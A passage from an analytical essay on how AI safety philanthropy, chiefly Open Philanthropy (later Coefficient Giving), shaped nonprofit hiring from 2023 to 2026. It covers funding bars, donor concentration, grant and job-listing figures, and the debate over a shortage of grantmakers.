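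Under the formula, yearly spending over a given number of years is also proportional to the donor's capital, so a fall in wealth reduces grants by the same proportion. A fund of $1 billion on the 20-year plan that loses half its value has to cut its yearly grants from $80 million to $40 million, and can raise them to only $60 million once it has recovered half the loss. Open Philanthropy avoided such a cut in 2022 because it was spending well below that rate. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that by March 2025 Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending required by its founders' plan to give away their money. The closer it gets to that level, the more directly a fall in its wealth would reduce the number of jobs it can pay for.

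### A bar set by value

Open Philanthropy's new bar was budget-based, set by how much the funder was willing to spend. Karnofsky accepted that a value-based bar would be better in theory. To set one, a funder estimates how much good each possible grant would do per dollar, for instance how much it would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe. It does the same for the grants it expects to make in future and finds the weakest one it would ever fund. It then makes every grant that beats this one, whatever the year's budget.

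A value-based bar would stop a funder from refusing a strong proposal in a crowded year and funding a weaker one later. Applicants' chances would also depend less on who else had applied. Funders use such bars in global health, where results are easier to measure. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy's 2023-2025 funding of $300 million* gives GiveWell's bar as ten times the value of handing cash to people in extreme poverty. In its own global health work, Open Philanthropy aimed for roughly one extra year of healthy life for every $50, about twice as demanding as before.

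Karnofsky had tried to produce similar numbers for longtermist grants and seen others try. None of the results convinced him enough to override his informal judgments, and he thought a good attempt would take time that his staff could better spend finding and assessing grants. When a commenter, Benjamin Todd, asked whether the weakest grants now had to achieve two or three times as much as before, Karnofsky had no good answer; he could rank grants but not say how much better one was than another.

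Berger, who became sole chief executive in 2023, later gave an argument relevant to Todd's question. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there. The good done by the next dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending, so halving the spending doubles it. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. When the fund collapsed, expected spending on catastrophic risks fell by more than half, so the value of an extra dollar should have more than doubled. The argument supports a much higher bar, but it depends on a forecast that was, in Berger's words, "very wrongly" made. It also does not help a grantmaker decide which grants to drop.

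### When a grant comes up for renewal

A nonprofit whose grant ran out in 2023 had to meet the new threshold, even if it had easily met the old one. That March, Karnofsky told a commenter to expect more discontinued grants than usual, though Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organizations time to plan.

Groups near the bar probably found it hardest to get money for permanent staff. Open Philanthropy hesitated over tier 5 partly because it might raise the bar again and did not want to take on implicit long-term commitments. Funding a permanent job creates that kind of commitment more than funding a conference or a prize does, because the employee expects to be paid the next year too.

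Some groups kept part of their funding. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* describes $2.96 million over two years for Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, an online forum for writing on reasoning and AI. LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects received $2.59 million, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. The description does not attribute this split to the new bar, but the split fits Open Philanthropy's practice of judging parts of a grant separately. Staff at the same organization could face quite different prospects depending on which project they worked on.

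A project could also fall below the bar even if it did what its funder had paid for. Open Philanthropy had helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when FTX's large commitments made money look plentiful. Berger reported that the venue had seen meaningful use but would no longer qualify for a grant, and Open Philanthropy asked its owner, Effective Ventures, to sell it. Berger also regretted the purchase's harm to the reputation of effective altruism. But he did not think an old grant falling short of a new bar was a big problem in itself. He argued that if a funder's grants all still looked good after expected funding had halved, the funder would have been spending too cautiously before.

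Employers could not easily tell how close they were to the funding threshold. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities understood that Open Philanthropy did not tell grantees their tiers, and offered to let it publish his organization's tier. A commenter called weeatquince, who worked with the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, wanted the whole list of grantees' tiers published. The longtermist bar was so unclear that the incubator was more hesitant to start groups that would have to meet it, and potential founders were put off too. Aleks_K, another commenter, objected that readers would mistake a rating of one grant for a rating of the whole organization.

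Telling each grantee its tier privately would have answered most of that objection and helped with hiring, since a group in tier 2 could offer permanent jobs with more confidence than a group in tier 5. But the information would have been rough, because staff had compiled the ranking quickly. A commenter called Jason suggested treating each placement as accurate only to within one tier, so a nonprofit placed in tier 4 could not have been sure it was safe.

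In March 2024, after the emergency had passed, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would keep the higher bar while trying to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks, its new name for longtermist work, over the next few years. He estimated that the set of opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though this might be slowing. At that pace the set would more than triple in three years, outgrowing the planned increase in spending, so the bar might have had to rise again. Even in 2026, when it expected to commit over $1 billion, Coefficient Giving planned to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets.

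### How much depends on one funder

A rejection does less damage when a nonprofit can apply to other funders. In the opening table of six funders, based on Manifund's November 2026 figures, Coefficient accounts for about 76% of the money given in 2025 and about 62% of the money expected in 2026. In an earlier edition of the same bulletin, which lists more funders and uses different estimates for some of them, the shares are about 72% and 56%.

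These shares are approximate, partly because of the double counting in the table. Using Coefficient's own, lower figure for 2025 reduces its share of the six from 76% to 74%. The 2026 figure counts commitments, some of which will pay salaries in 2027 or later. Coefficient also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures, so its share differs from the share that comes from Tuna and Moskovitz.

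The fall in Coefficient's share between the two years is also less reassuring than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one new funder, the OpenAI Foundation. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share of the 2026 money would be about 73%. Manifund notes that the other big funders are long established in the field, and that AI's growing prominence has not yet attracted much money from new donors.

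An organization with a long list of supporters can still have the same dependence on one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) recommended a grant of $28.7 million over three years to FAR.AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. If the announced total includes that grant in full, the grant could make up as much as 95% of it.

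### Donors who lose money together

Having several funders protects a nonprofit only if they are unlikely to cut their grants at the same time. Suppose each of two funders has a one in ten chance of withdrawing next year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is one in a hundred. If the risks are correlated because both funders hold the same asset and would withdraw only if its price collapsed, the chance of losing both is one in ten, the same as with a single funder.

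Many AI safety donors made their money in technology or crypto, so their giving has been heavily exposed to those markets. Jaan Tallinn tied his giving to the price of one asset. From 2020, he pledged to fund grants each year worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports a low of $2,100 in 2024, which made the minimum $42 million. With a low of $1,000, it would have been $20 million. He funded $51 million in grants in 2024, more than the formula required, and the pledge has since ended. While it lasted, a crash in crypto prices could have reduced both Tallinn's giving and FTX's, since much of FTX's fortune was also in crypto.

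Technology shares and crypto both fell in 2022, and the drop in Meta's share price hurt Open Philanthropy in the same year that FTX failed. Moskovitz has gradually sold Meta shares to diversify, but the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in one AI company. A general fall in the value of technology companies could therefore still hurt both of the largest funders.

Even funders that share no assets affect one another, because grantees who lose one donor apply to the rest. Tallinn described SFF's funds as "ridiculously contested" when explaining an experiment meant to get applicants to seek money from more donors.

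### When the donor withdraws

A donor can also stop funding an area even when it has not lost money. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It did not end any whole program, and it planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing areas. Its leaders explained that they had expanded into too many fields and lacked the time and energy to engage with them all. They added that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work and that Open Philanthropy's staff did not make the decision.

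For a project to get a grant from Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's staff had to think it was good enough, and Good Ventures had to be willing to give it attention and stand behind it. A nonprofit could therefore lose its funding even if the staff rated its work highly.

Cuts that were small for Good Ventures could be large for the groups affected. A contributor to the EA Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. That funding had supported much of what Rethink Priorities did over the previous 18 months. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund the group's insect welfare work through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The contributor thought Rethink Priorities had also lost significant money for research on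 whether AI systems could be sentient, but called this estimate speculative.

The thread also reports that Lightcone could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. Lightcone survived, but *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025) still asked the public for about $2 million to fund it through 2026. These accounts show organizations losing funders, but none identifies a job that ended as a result, and Good Ventures did not publish a list of the grantees it dropped.

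Some of Good Ventures' funding limits were political. In the thread, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to fund anything associated with the American right. Another participant said this was false. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some conservative groups with useful ideas on AI policy might not suit Good Ventures. By then, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on the moral status of AI systems and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work case by case. A group that had laid off its specialists in 2024 would have needed to rebuild its team to benefit.

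### The case for more funders

That acknowledgment comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which invites other donors into the field. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, claimed it could typically offer them grant opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the weakest AI safety grants Good Ventures was making.

A funder trying to do the most good should take the better grants first, so a gap that large needs explaining. Part of the reason is that Good Ventures had declined some of the better grants. Policy groups also benefit from donors who suit their audience. A European group, for example, benefits from recognizably European money, which Good Ventures cannot supply. Open Philanthropy added that independent donors could correct its mistakes. It had been slow to act on its view that AI progress was making technical safety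 research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

Open Philanthropy made the estimate of two to five times itself, while it was seeking donors to advise. The estimate also predates the large rise in grants in 2026, which may have changed how good the remaining opportunities are. But the argument about donors who fit a group's politics or region does not depend on the exact number.

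Outside donors also affect hiring because many of the strongest grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a nonprofit will take at most a share c of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept c ÷ (1 − c) dollars more. That is $1 (the figure Open Philanthropy gives) if the limit is one half, and 50 cents if it is one third. A group with a limit of one half that wants to make a $200,000 hire must raise $100,000 elsewhere, even if Good Ventures would pay the whole amount.

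More funders also mean more paperwork. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post about a project to share information between funders, describes grantees applying to five sources with slightly different forms asking the same questions. If each application took the 20 hours that a Coefficient investigation usually takes, five would take about two and a half weeks of full-time work. A group of 50 can give this work to a fundraiser, but in a group of four it probably falls to the director, who may also be the lead researcher. For a group that small, a second funder whose wealth comes from a different source is likely to be worth the extra paperwork, but a fifth may not be.

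### Reserves and longer grants

A nonprofit can also protect its staff by building reserves, which help whether a donor has become poorer, raised its bar or changed its mind. But a group that spends $5 million a year needs another $2.5 million to go from six months of reserves to twelve, enough to employ five more people at $200,000 each for two and a half years. If good work on AI safety is more useful now than later, as Coefficient believes, keeping that money in the bank gives up a lot of good. Reserves of six to twelve months give a group enough time to apply elsewhere after a rejection, but no reserve it could afford would replace a funder that has left for good.

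Multi-year grants let a nonprofit offer longer contracts without building up as much cash of its own. In exchange, the funder gives up the chance to move the money if it finds something better or has to raise its threshold. Other grantees may also face deeper cuts if the funder's budget shrinks. Suppose a funder plans to give $100 million this year and has already promised $60 million of it under earlier grants. If its budget falls by 20%, it has $20 million left for new grants and renewals, half of the $40 million it had planned.

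Established groups are the most likely to have promises of longer funding, since Coefficient usually gives new AI governance grantees only one or two years. In a downturn, the established groups' staff would be relatively safe, while new organizations and people looking for a first job in the field would face most of the cuts.

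## Whether openings rose with grants from 2023 to 2026

If grantmakers' budgets drive job openings, the two should rise and fall together, with openings usually following grants by some months. Causation is the hardest part to check. Public alarm about AI, for example, could lead donors to give more and governments to hire more in the same year, so both totals would rise without either causing the other.

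Grants and job listings both grew between 2023 and 2026, but grants grew much faster. The steepest known rise in listings came in 2023, just after the largest funder raised its standard for making grants. The link between grants and listings is easier to see at individual organizations, a few of which received large grants in 2026 and advertised many jobs within months.

### What the largest funder committed

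In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (attracting people to the field and training them). It committed $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on course to commit over $1 billion for the year, about six times the 2024 total. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Grants for technical research grew fastest. According to Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, they rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That leaves about $122 million for everything else in 2024 and $194 million in 2025, a rise of around 60%, assuming that both documents categorize grants the same way. Berger had earlier put the 2024 technical figure at roughly $50 million and conceded that spending had been too slow. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people for the work, and disappointment with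 its older technical grants had added to the delay.

These yearly totals begin in 2024, and the figures for earlier years measure different things. Open Philanthropy's public database shows about $46 million in AI safety grants in 2023. The 2024 total of $168 million is nearly four times as large, but an unknown part of the difference comes from what each total includes. *New roles on my team*, a hiring announcement from Open Philanthropy's AI staff, reports that technical safety giving in 2022 and 2023 was considerably larger than in the several years before. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* compiles grants across effective altruism's causes, and a reader calculated from its figures that longtermist grants overall were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Funding for technical AI safety therefore probably held up in 2023 while longtermist funding in general shrank a little.

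The public database causes some of the confusion. Berger explained that it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, who supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Grants are also added to the database late. One of Jacco's readers found signs that it was missing as much as half of the 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Jacco first concluded that grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022, but dropped that claim after adding unpublished grants and more funders. Comparing the first version with job listings would have shown openings rising while funding fell.

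Forecasts can also mislead when they cover different causes. In a hiring notice with a May 2026 deadline, Coefficient Giving expected to allocate around $1 billion that year across AI safety and catastrophic biological risk together. The September figure of over $1 billion excludes biosecurity, which had received more than $150 million by then. Planned AI giving therefore rose between the two announcements, even though the figures look similar.

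Other funders grew as well. Manifund reports that Longview directed more than twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024.

### What the job board listed

The best public record of openings is the job board run by the career advice group 80,000 Hours. The group's *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* gives an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of two thirds. Most of that growth had happened by the start of 2024, because the monthly count climbed throughout 2023 and then levelled off. It reached a record in January 2025.

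A larger dataset from the same board holds 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from March 13, 2023 to March 9, 2026, or about 102 a month. The averages imply about 2,016 listings over 2023 and 2024, of which at most about 150 would have appeared before the larger dataset begins. Subtracting the rest from 3,654 leaves between 1,640 and 1,790 postings for the 14 months after December 2024. That is 115 to 125 a month, or about 10% to 20% more than in 2024. This rough estimate assumes that both sources count the same kinds of job.

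| Year | Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | AI roles listed by 80,000 Hours, monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No comparable total | 63 |
| 2024 | $168 million | 105 |
| 2025 | $351 million | About 115 to 125 (estimate, to early March 2026) |
| 2026 | On course for over $1 billion | No count after early March |

Commitments more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while listings grew by perhaps a tenth or a fifth. This is the only year-to-year change with figures in both columns, and one change can't establish a pattern. The listings data also end five months before August 2026, when commitments totaled $352 million. If grants drive openings, the effect should be largest in late 2026 and 2027, but nobody has published a count for that period.

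In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced that its job board had stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change (*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). That change alone will raise AI's share of the listings, so a fair comparison across years needs the number of AI jobs rather than their share.

A bigger problem is that these counts include companies and governments, which don't depend on grants. The larger dataset does have a class for non-governmental organizations (NGOs), with 440 postings from 53 employers. The analyst who compiled the list of NGOs first had the AI model Claude sort the board's 540 employers by type, but Claude labelled many private companies as NGOs. The analyst then picked the NGOs by judgment, with some help from Claude, and accepted that the list might miss lesser-known ones. AI companies account for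 645 postings, public institutions for 386 and universities for 229. The remaining 1,954, more than half of the total, are unclassified.

The figure of 440 is almost certainly too low. It would make NGOs only 12% of the dataset and put them well behind the AI companies. But 80,000 Hours, using its own labels, found that nonprofit jobs were the most common kind in 2023 and 2024, except briefly in early 2024, when both companies and governments overtook them. Nonprofits in the unsorted half would explain the difference.

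A posting does not always correspond to one job. Some employers post the same role twice, some hire several people from one advertisement, and a few postings only invite people to express interest. The published NGO figure averages about 12 postings a month over three years, but it has no breakdown by year, so readers cannot tell whether the number was rising.

### Why listings rose just after the bar did

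The delay between grants and hiring explains some of the puzzle. Many grants last one to three years, so a nonprofit advertising jobs in 2023 could have been spending money promised in 2021 or 2022, before Open Philanthropy became choosier. Technical safety giving was also higher in 2022 and 2023 than before, so the higher bar did not mean less money for every kind of work.

With the same delay, the higher bar and the slow technical grantmaking that Berger regretted would have held back hiring in 2024, when listings levelled off. The fit is only decent. The record in January 2025 fits less well because it came before most of that year's increase in grants, though a single month may mean little.

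Government and company hiring is the best-documented explanation for the rise. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The institute accounts for 215 of the 386 public-sector postings in the larger dataset, and Anthropic accounts for 253 of the 645 from AI companies. These two employers, neither of which needed a grant from Coefficient to hire, together posted more jobs than all 53 NGOs.

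Rising concern about AI probably explains much of this. 80,000 Hours links the growth in jobs to AI's progress and to risks that had become easier to see. Coefficient Giving cites rapid progress in AI as a main reason for its larger grants in 2026. When the same events influence donors, ministers and company executives, grants and openings can rise together even if the grants don't pay for the new jobs.

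The board's own staff also affected the count. They became better at finding jobs over time, and they list only roles that they think could help reduce the largest risks from AI. For instance, listings that asked for policy skills increased after mid-2023, around the time that 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Probably employers wanted more policy staff and the board's staff also looked harder for such jobs, but the count cannot separate the two effects.

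The listings could understate growth because some jobs never reach the board. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but they may not advertise those posts. For its *Half-year update*, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations about the board. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates, so employers found most of them elsewhere.

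Private searches may also be growing. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that 80,000 Hours' headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organizations in one quarter of 2026. Employers contacted about three times as many of the recommended candidates as in a typical quarter. A better search tool could explain part of that increase. But if employers are moving from public advertisements to headhunters, listings will miss some of the hiring that the new grants pay for.

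### What large grants did inside single organizations

Kairos, a nonprofit that runs training programs and supports university AI safety groups, reports that it had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient. At the time of the announcement, it was advertising ten roles and aimed to have 18 staff by the end of the year.

Most of the staff growth so far had therefore come before the announcement. Kairos decided in February to expand, partly because more funding was available and partly because it had come to think that the field was short of generalists. It was also more confident that it could run ambitious projects. Some of the effect of money on hiring therefore came from funding Kairos knew was available in the field before it announced this grant.

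The grant is also far larger than the payroll. The highest advertised base salary was $270,000. If all 18 staff earned that much, base pay would be about $4.9 million a year, or a fifth of the grant's $25 million a year. Kairos also plans to fund regional organizers, run more workshops and incubate new organizations. Some of that money will pay people whose jobs won't appear as openings at Kairos.

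Epoch AI was already growing before its large grant. Its *2025 impact report* (2026) records that it raised over $10 million in 2025. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years, more than double their support over the previous four years, and Coefficient reports that Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total, which suggests Coefficient is paying in yearly instalments. Coefficient had given Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025.

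Epoch was preparing to recruit before October. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* advertised its opening for a talent scout, with a salary of $130,000 and a deadline of July 17, 2026. The scout would build recruitment from scratch and find researchers, engineers and support staff. An organization that expects to hire only one or two people doesn't usually need a talent scout. But Epoch could triple its capacity without tripling its staff, because it can also spend the money on computing power and data.

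Resolution is a new organization, so its whole staff will look like growth. It works on alignment theory, looking for principled reasons to trust that an AI system will behave well in situations its developers cannot control. It launched as Sequent, hoping to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient then approved a $160 million grant, its largest for AI safety and nearly as much as it had committed to the whole portfolio in 2024.

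Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. For part of the grant, then, hiring leads to funding, because Resolution has to fill posts before it gets the money. It was already recruiting for research, engineering, operations and security when it launched, before it announced the grant. When it announced the grant, it invited more applications from research scientists, engineers and operations staff.

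The field's net gain in jobs will be smaller than Resolution's headcount. Resolution's seven named founders came from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, another alignment research group, and more researchers from both are joining them. Each move adds a job to the field only if the old employer hires a replacement or would have had to cut the post anyway. Resolution doesn't plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge this could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers.

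Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research a grant of more than $70 million over two years, but it reports no staff numbers for the lab from before or after. The grant shows that the lab can afford to expand, but not how many people it has hired.

These grants help explain why commitments grew so much faster than listings. Redwood, Epoch and Kairos were promised about $188 million in total, or about $83 million a year if each grant is spread evenly over the two or three years it covers. Counting the full $188 million in 2026 makes the money available for salaries that year look more than twice as large as it is. Coefficient Giving has also encouraged grantees to budget more for computing power and to pay higher salaries, neither of which creates new posts. Grants have also become larger. Most of Coefficient's grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so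 a few employers' hiring plans now affect the number of openings much more than they used to.

### Groups that shrank or lost a funder

Some organizations lost support while the total rose. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $1,866,559, enough for about one year of operations (*Center for AI Safety exit grant*, 2023). An exit grant ends a funder's support but gives the recipient time to look for money elsewhere. The grant description gives no reason for the decision. The timing fits the higher bar but doesn't prove a connection, and the loss of a funder doesn't prove that the center cut jobs.

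Reports of downsizing come mainly from neighboring fields. A reader of Jacco's post wrote that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had been forced to downsize massively. The reader added that two groups that study catastrophic risks more broadly, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had also shrunk. This is weak evidence because the reader gave no staff numbers or dates.

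The comment challenged a quick analysis in which Jacco had found more money for AI and about the same for other catastrophic risks. The reader asked why the best-known groups outside AI were shrinking if funding there was level. Jacco replied that the breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy's grants and left out SFF and EA Funds. A group could have lost money from either of those without the loss appearing in the data. Total funding for a field can also stay level while money moves from old grantees to new ones.

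Within AI safety, the Long-Term Future Fund was giving less by mid-2026 than it once had, according to Manifund. Its median grant was about $25,000, and grants of that size to individuals don't appear on job boards, so job listings would not show the decline. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. Manifund expected BlueDot to give about $4 million that year, close to the estimated $4.3 million that the Long-Term Future Fund gave to AI safety in 2023.

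## Whether money or people limits hiring

Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to AI safety between 2024 and 2025, while job listings grew by perhaps 10% or 20%. Multi-year grants and spending on computing power explain part of that gap. Another possible reason is that some employers had the money to hire but couldn't find the people they wanted.

An organization is funding-constrained if it would hire more good people with more money, and talent-constrained if it has the money but cannot find people it judges suitable. A hypothetical 10% increase in its staff budget would show which applies. If it could then employ about 10% more good people, money was the limit. If it saved the increase or spent it on higher pay without employing more people, a shortage of suitable people was the limit.

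Both money and people would limit hiring at many organizations, because they lack money for one post and candidates for another. Suppose a nonprofit with 20 staff and a $5 million staff budget gets another $500,000, enough for two people at its average cost. It has 50 good applicants for junior research posts, but its researchers have no time to supervise anyone else, and it has looked for a research manager for a year without success. Until it finds one, it can't use the money to hire juniors. The manager could then supervise six juniors, but after paying the manager, the nonprofit could afford only one.

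Hiring can also be limited by a shortage of people outside the organization, such as founders to start new nonprofits and grantmakers to review plans for expansion. A nonprofit waiting for a funder's decision is funding-constrained by the test above, even when the funder has plenty of money but too few staff. Much of the public debate in 2026 was about whether a shortage of grantmakers was holding the field back in this way.

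### The argument for a grantmaker shortage

Luke Muehlhauser, who hires grantmakers for one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, posts on the EA Forum as lukeprog. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), which he published that May to attract applicants, he argued roughly as follows:

1. AI is advancing at an unprecedented pace, and companies, governments and nonprofits have built very little of what the world needs to cope with it.
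2. Dozens of donors hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years.
3. Very few people can find and check projects for these donors, or recruit founders where no project exists.
4. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year.
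5. When a strong candidate declines an offer, Coefficient often has nobody else to hire. It regularly ends hiring rounds with fewer new staff than it planned.

He concluded that the next people Coefficient hired would be among the most influential in AI safety.

Julian Hazell had made a similar case in March, having just left Coefficient for another funder, the Astralis Foundation. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the guess and had little confidence in it. At Coefficient, Hazell had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly good enough rejected, or left waiting too long, because nobody had time to assess them properly. Hazell also thought that new grantmakers would increase the total funding available, because donors would give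 more if more people could vet projects for them.

If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each directs $17 million to $33 million on average. Muehlhauser's minimum for a newcomer is near the top of that range, which is plausible at the field's largest funder. But the loss from hiring one fewer grantmaker is probably well below the amount that person would have directed, because colleagues would presumably still make the largest and clearest grants, leaving the smaller or harder ones undone.

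### Five groups that could each take $10 million

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organizations able to make good use of another $10 million each. He listed Palisade and Apollo (which test AI models for dangerous behavior), METR, MATS, and Tarbell (which supports journalism about AI). The list was a quick illustration that he hadn't researched. Still, $50 million is more than Muehlhauser's minimum for a new grantmaker's first year, and giving it to well-known groups should not take a year of work.

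Alexander pointed to SFF, which had sometimes hired him as a temporary evaluator. SFF takes on people who know the field but may lack years of experience, and within a month or two they direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and need money. Alexander argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. He could not see how SFF could be doing good while Coefficient was begging for grantmakers and these groups still lacked money.

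Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly might still have a funding gap:

- The group wants money from other funders, which is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- The group could do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to clear Coefficient's funding bar.
- The group has only recently become able to use more money. Coefficient funded it not long ago and can't reassess every grantee every few months.
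- The group is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion, and no grantmaker is free.

He added that Alexander's information might sometimes be out of date, because a group could have just won a large grant that few people knew about yet. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

More grantmakers would help groups that are waiting to be assessed or reassessed. They would not help a group whose plans fall below the bar, and would do little for one that already has as much of Coefficient's money as it wants. Muehlhauser chose not to discuss particular groups, and he did not estimate how many gaps each reason explains or how much money was held up by a lack of staff time. His answer therefore shows that funding gaps can coexist with a grantmaker shortage, but not that the shortage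 causes most of them. A commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant, so that SFF could concentrate on groups that Coefficient liked but had no time to assess.

Muehlhauser's better reply was that new staff on his team would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, in which staff help start projects instead of waiting for proposals. As far as he knew, SFF gave nearly all its grants to applicants. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar, so SFF's speed is weak evidence of how many people that work needs.

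### Whether more grantmakers would fix it

Aaron Scher, another commenter, asked what a real shortage of grantmakers would look like. Scher considered the four combinations of plentiful or scarce money and many or few strong applicants. With plenty of both, a funder can set a fairly low bar, though it may want more staff to handle the volume and avoid harmful projects. Scher thought the field in 2026 had plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, reading proposals faster achieves little, and extra grantmakers help only if they can bring about good projects that would not otherwise exist.

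The answer therefore depends on whether active grantmaking works, and there is little public evidence about that. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had already had strong success with it, often by finding founders outside its own networks who went on to build large organizations. Hazell pointed to the early grant that helped start MATS, but acknowledged that many of the best examples were too sensitive to publish. A few successes can't show how often the approach works without a list of the attempts that failed. Scher expected active grantmaking to be hard, and warned that nearly every team thinks it needs more people.

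Marcus Abramovitch doubted that the field was short of grantmakers. Extrapolating from an earlier estimate, Abramovitch put the field at about 1,400 full-time workers and assumed there were 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. If a typical organization has ten staff, each grantmaker would look after fewer than three organizations. In addition, many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

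A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that Abramovitch was using the wrong ratio. In cb's view, the relevant number is how many people could do useful work with funding, including those who have not yet entered the field. cb added that renewals can take time because grantmakers also help grantees with strategy and important hires. Abramovitch was unconvinced, arguing that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

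Coefficient Giving has increased the amount each grantmaker can handle. A funder's yearly total is the number of grantmakers, times the grants each one makes, times the average grant size, so a funder can give more without hiring. In spring 2026, two Coefficient staff led a project to speed up grantmaking. Coefficient shortened investigations, simplified approvals, and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. The fastest case it describes is the 12-day approval of $10 million for the mathematicians' institute. It has also made much larger grants and started Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious new organizations, particularly among staff at AI companies.

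With these changes, the number of grantmakers limits total spending less than Muehlhauser's argument suggests. Small employers benefit less from them, because a grantmaker who approves one $20 million grant instead of twenty $1 million grants saves time by dealing with fewer groups.

Coefficient could also lower its standards for new grantmakers. A commenter, Robi Rahman, asked why Coefficient did not make an offer to the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but that it would not hire anyone below a high bar for fit, partly because managers' time was scarce too. Others found this hard to reconcile with the claim that each missing grantmaker leaves millions unspent. If the claim is right, even a fairly weak grantmaker seems worth some of a manager's time, unless that person would make harmful grants or slow down better colleagues. Muehlhauser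 did not say which of these risks he had in mind.

Funders may also be limited in how fast they can absorb new staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of public posts on hiring in the field, notes that Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year and that Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. Its author guesses that faster growth might lower quality, though neither funder has said so.

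### What applicants meet

Coefficient's May 2026 hiring round was for grantmakers and senior generalists in AI and biosecurity. Coefficient extended the deadline because it had too few applications. The round received over 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that a commenter posted in June. Successful applications tended to show earlier involvement in the field, good ideas for projects to fund, and clear reasoning in a short written task.

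Both statements can be true if few of the applicants had what Coefficient wanted, but the rejected ones understandably felt misled. The commenter AnonSoothsayer complained that employers tell people the field is desperate for staff and then tell them that too many applied. AnonSoothsayer argued that an employer isn't talent-constrained if it has even one qualified candidate and leaves the post empty over "fit". The usual definition can't settle this, because it refers to people the employer "judges suitable" and outsiders can't check that judgment. An employer could test its standards by hiring a few people just below its bar and comparing their work with that of people just above it.

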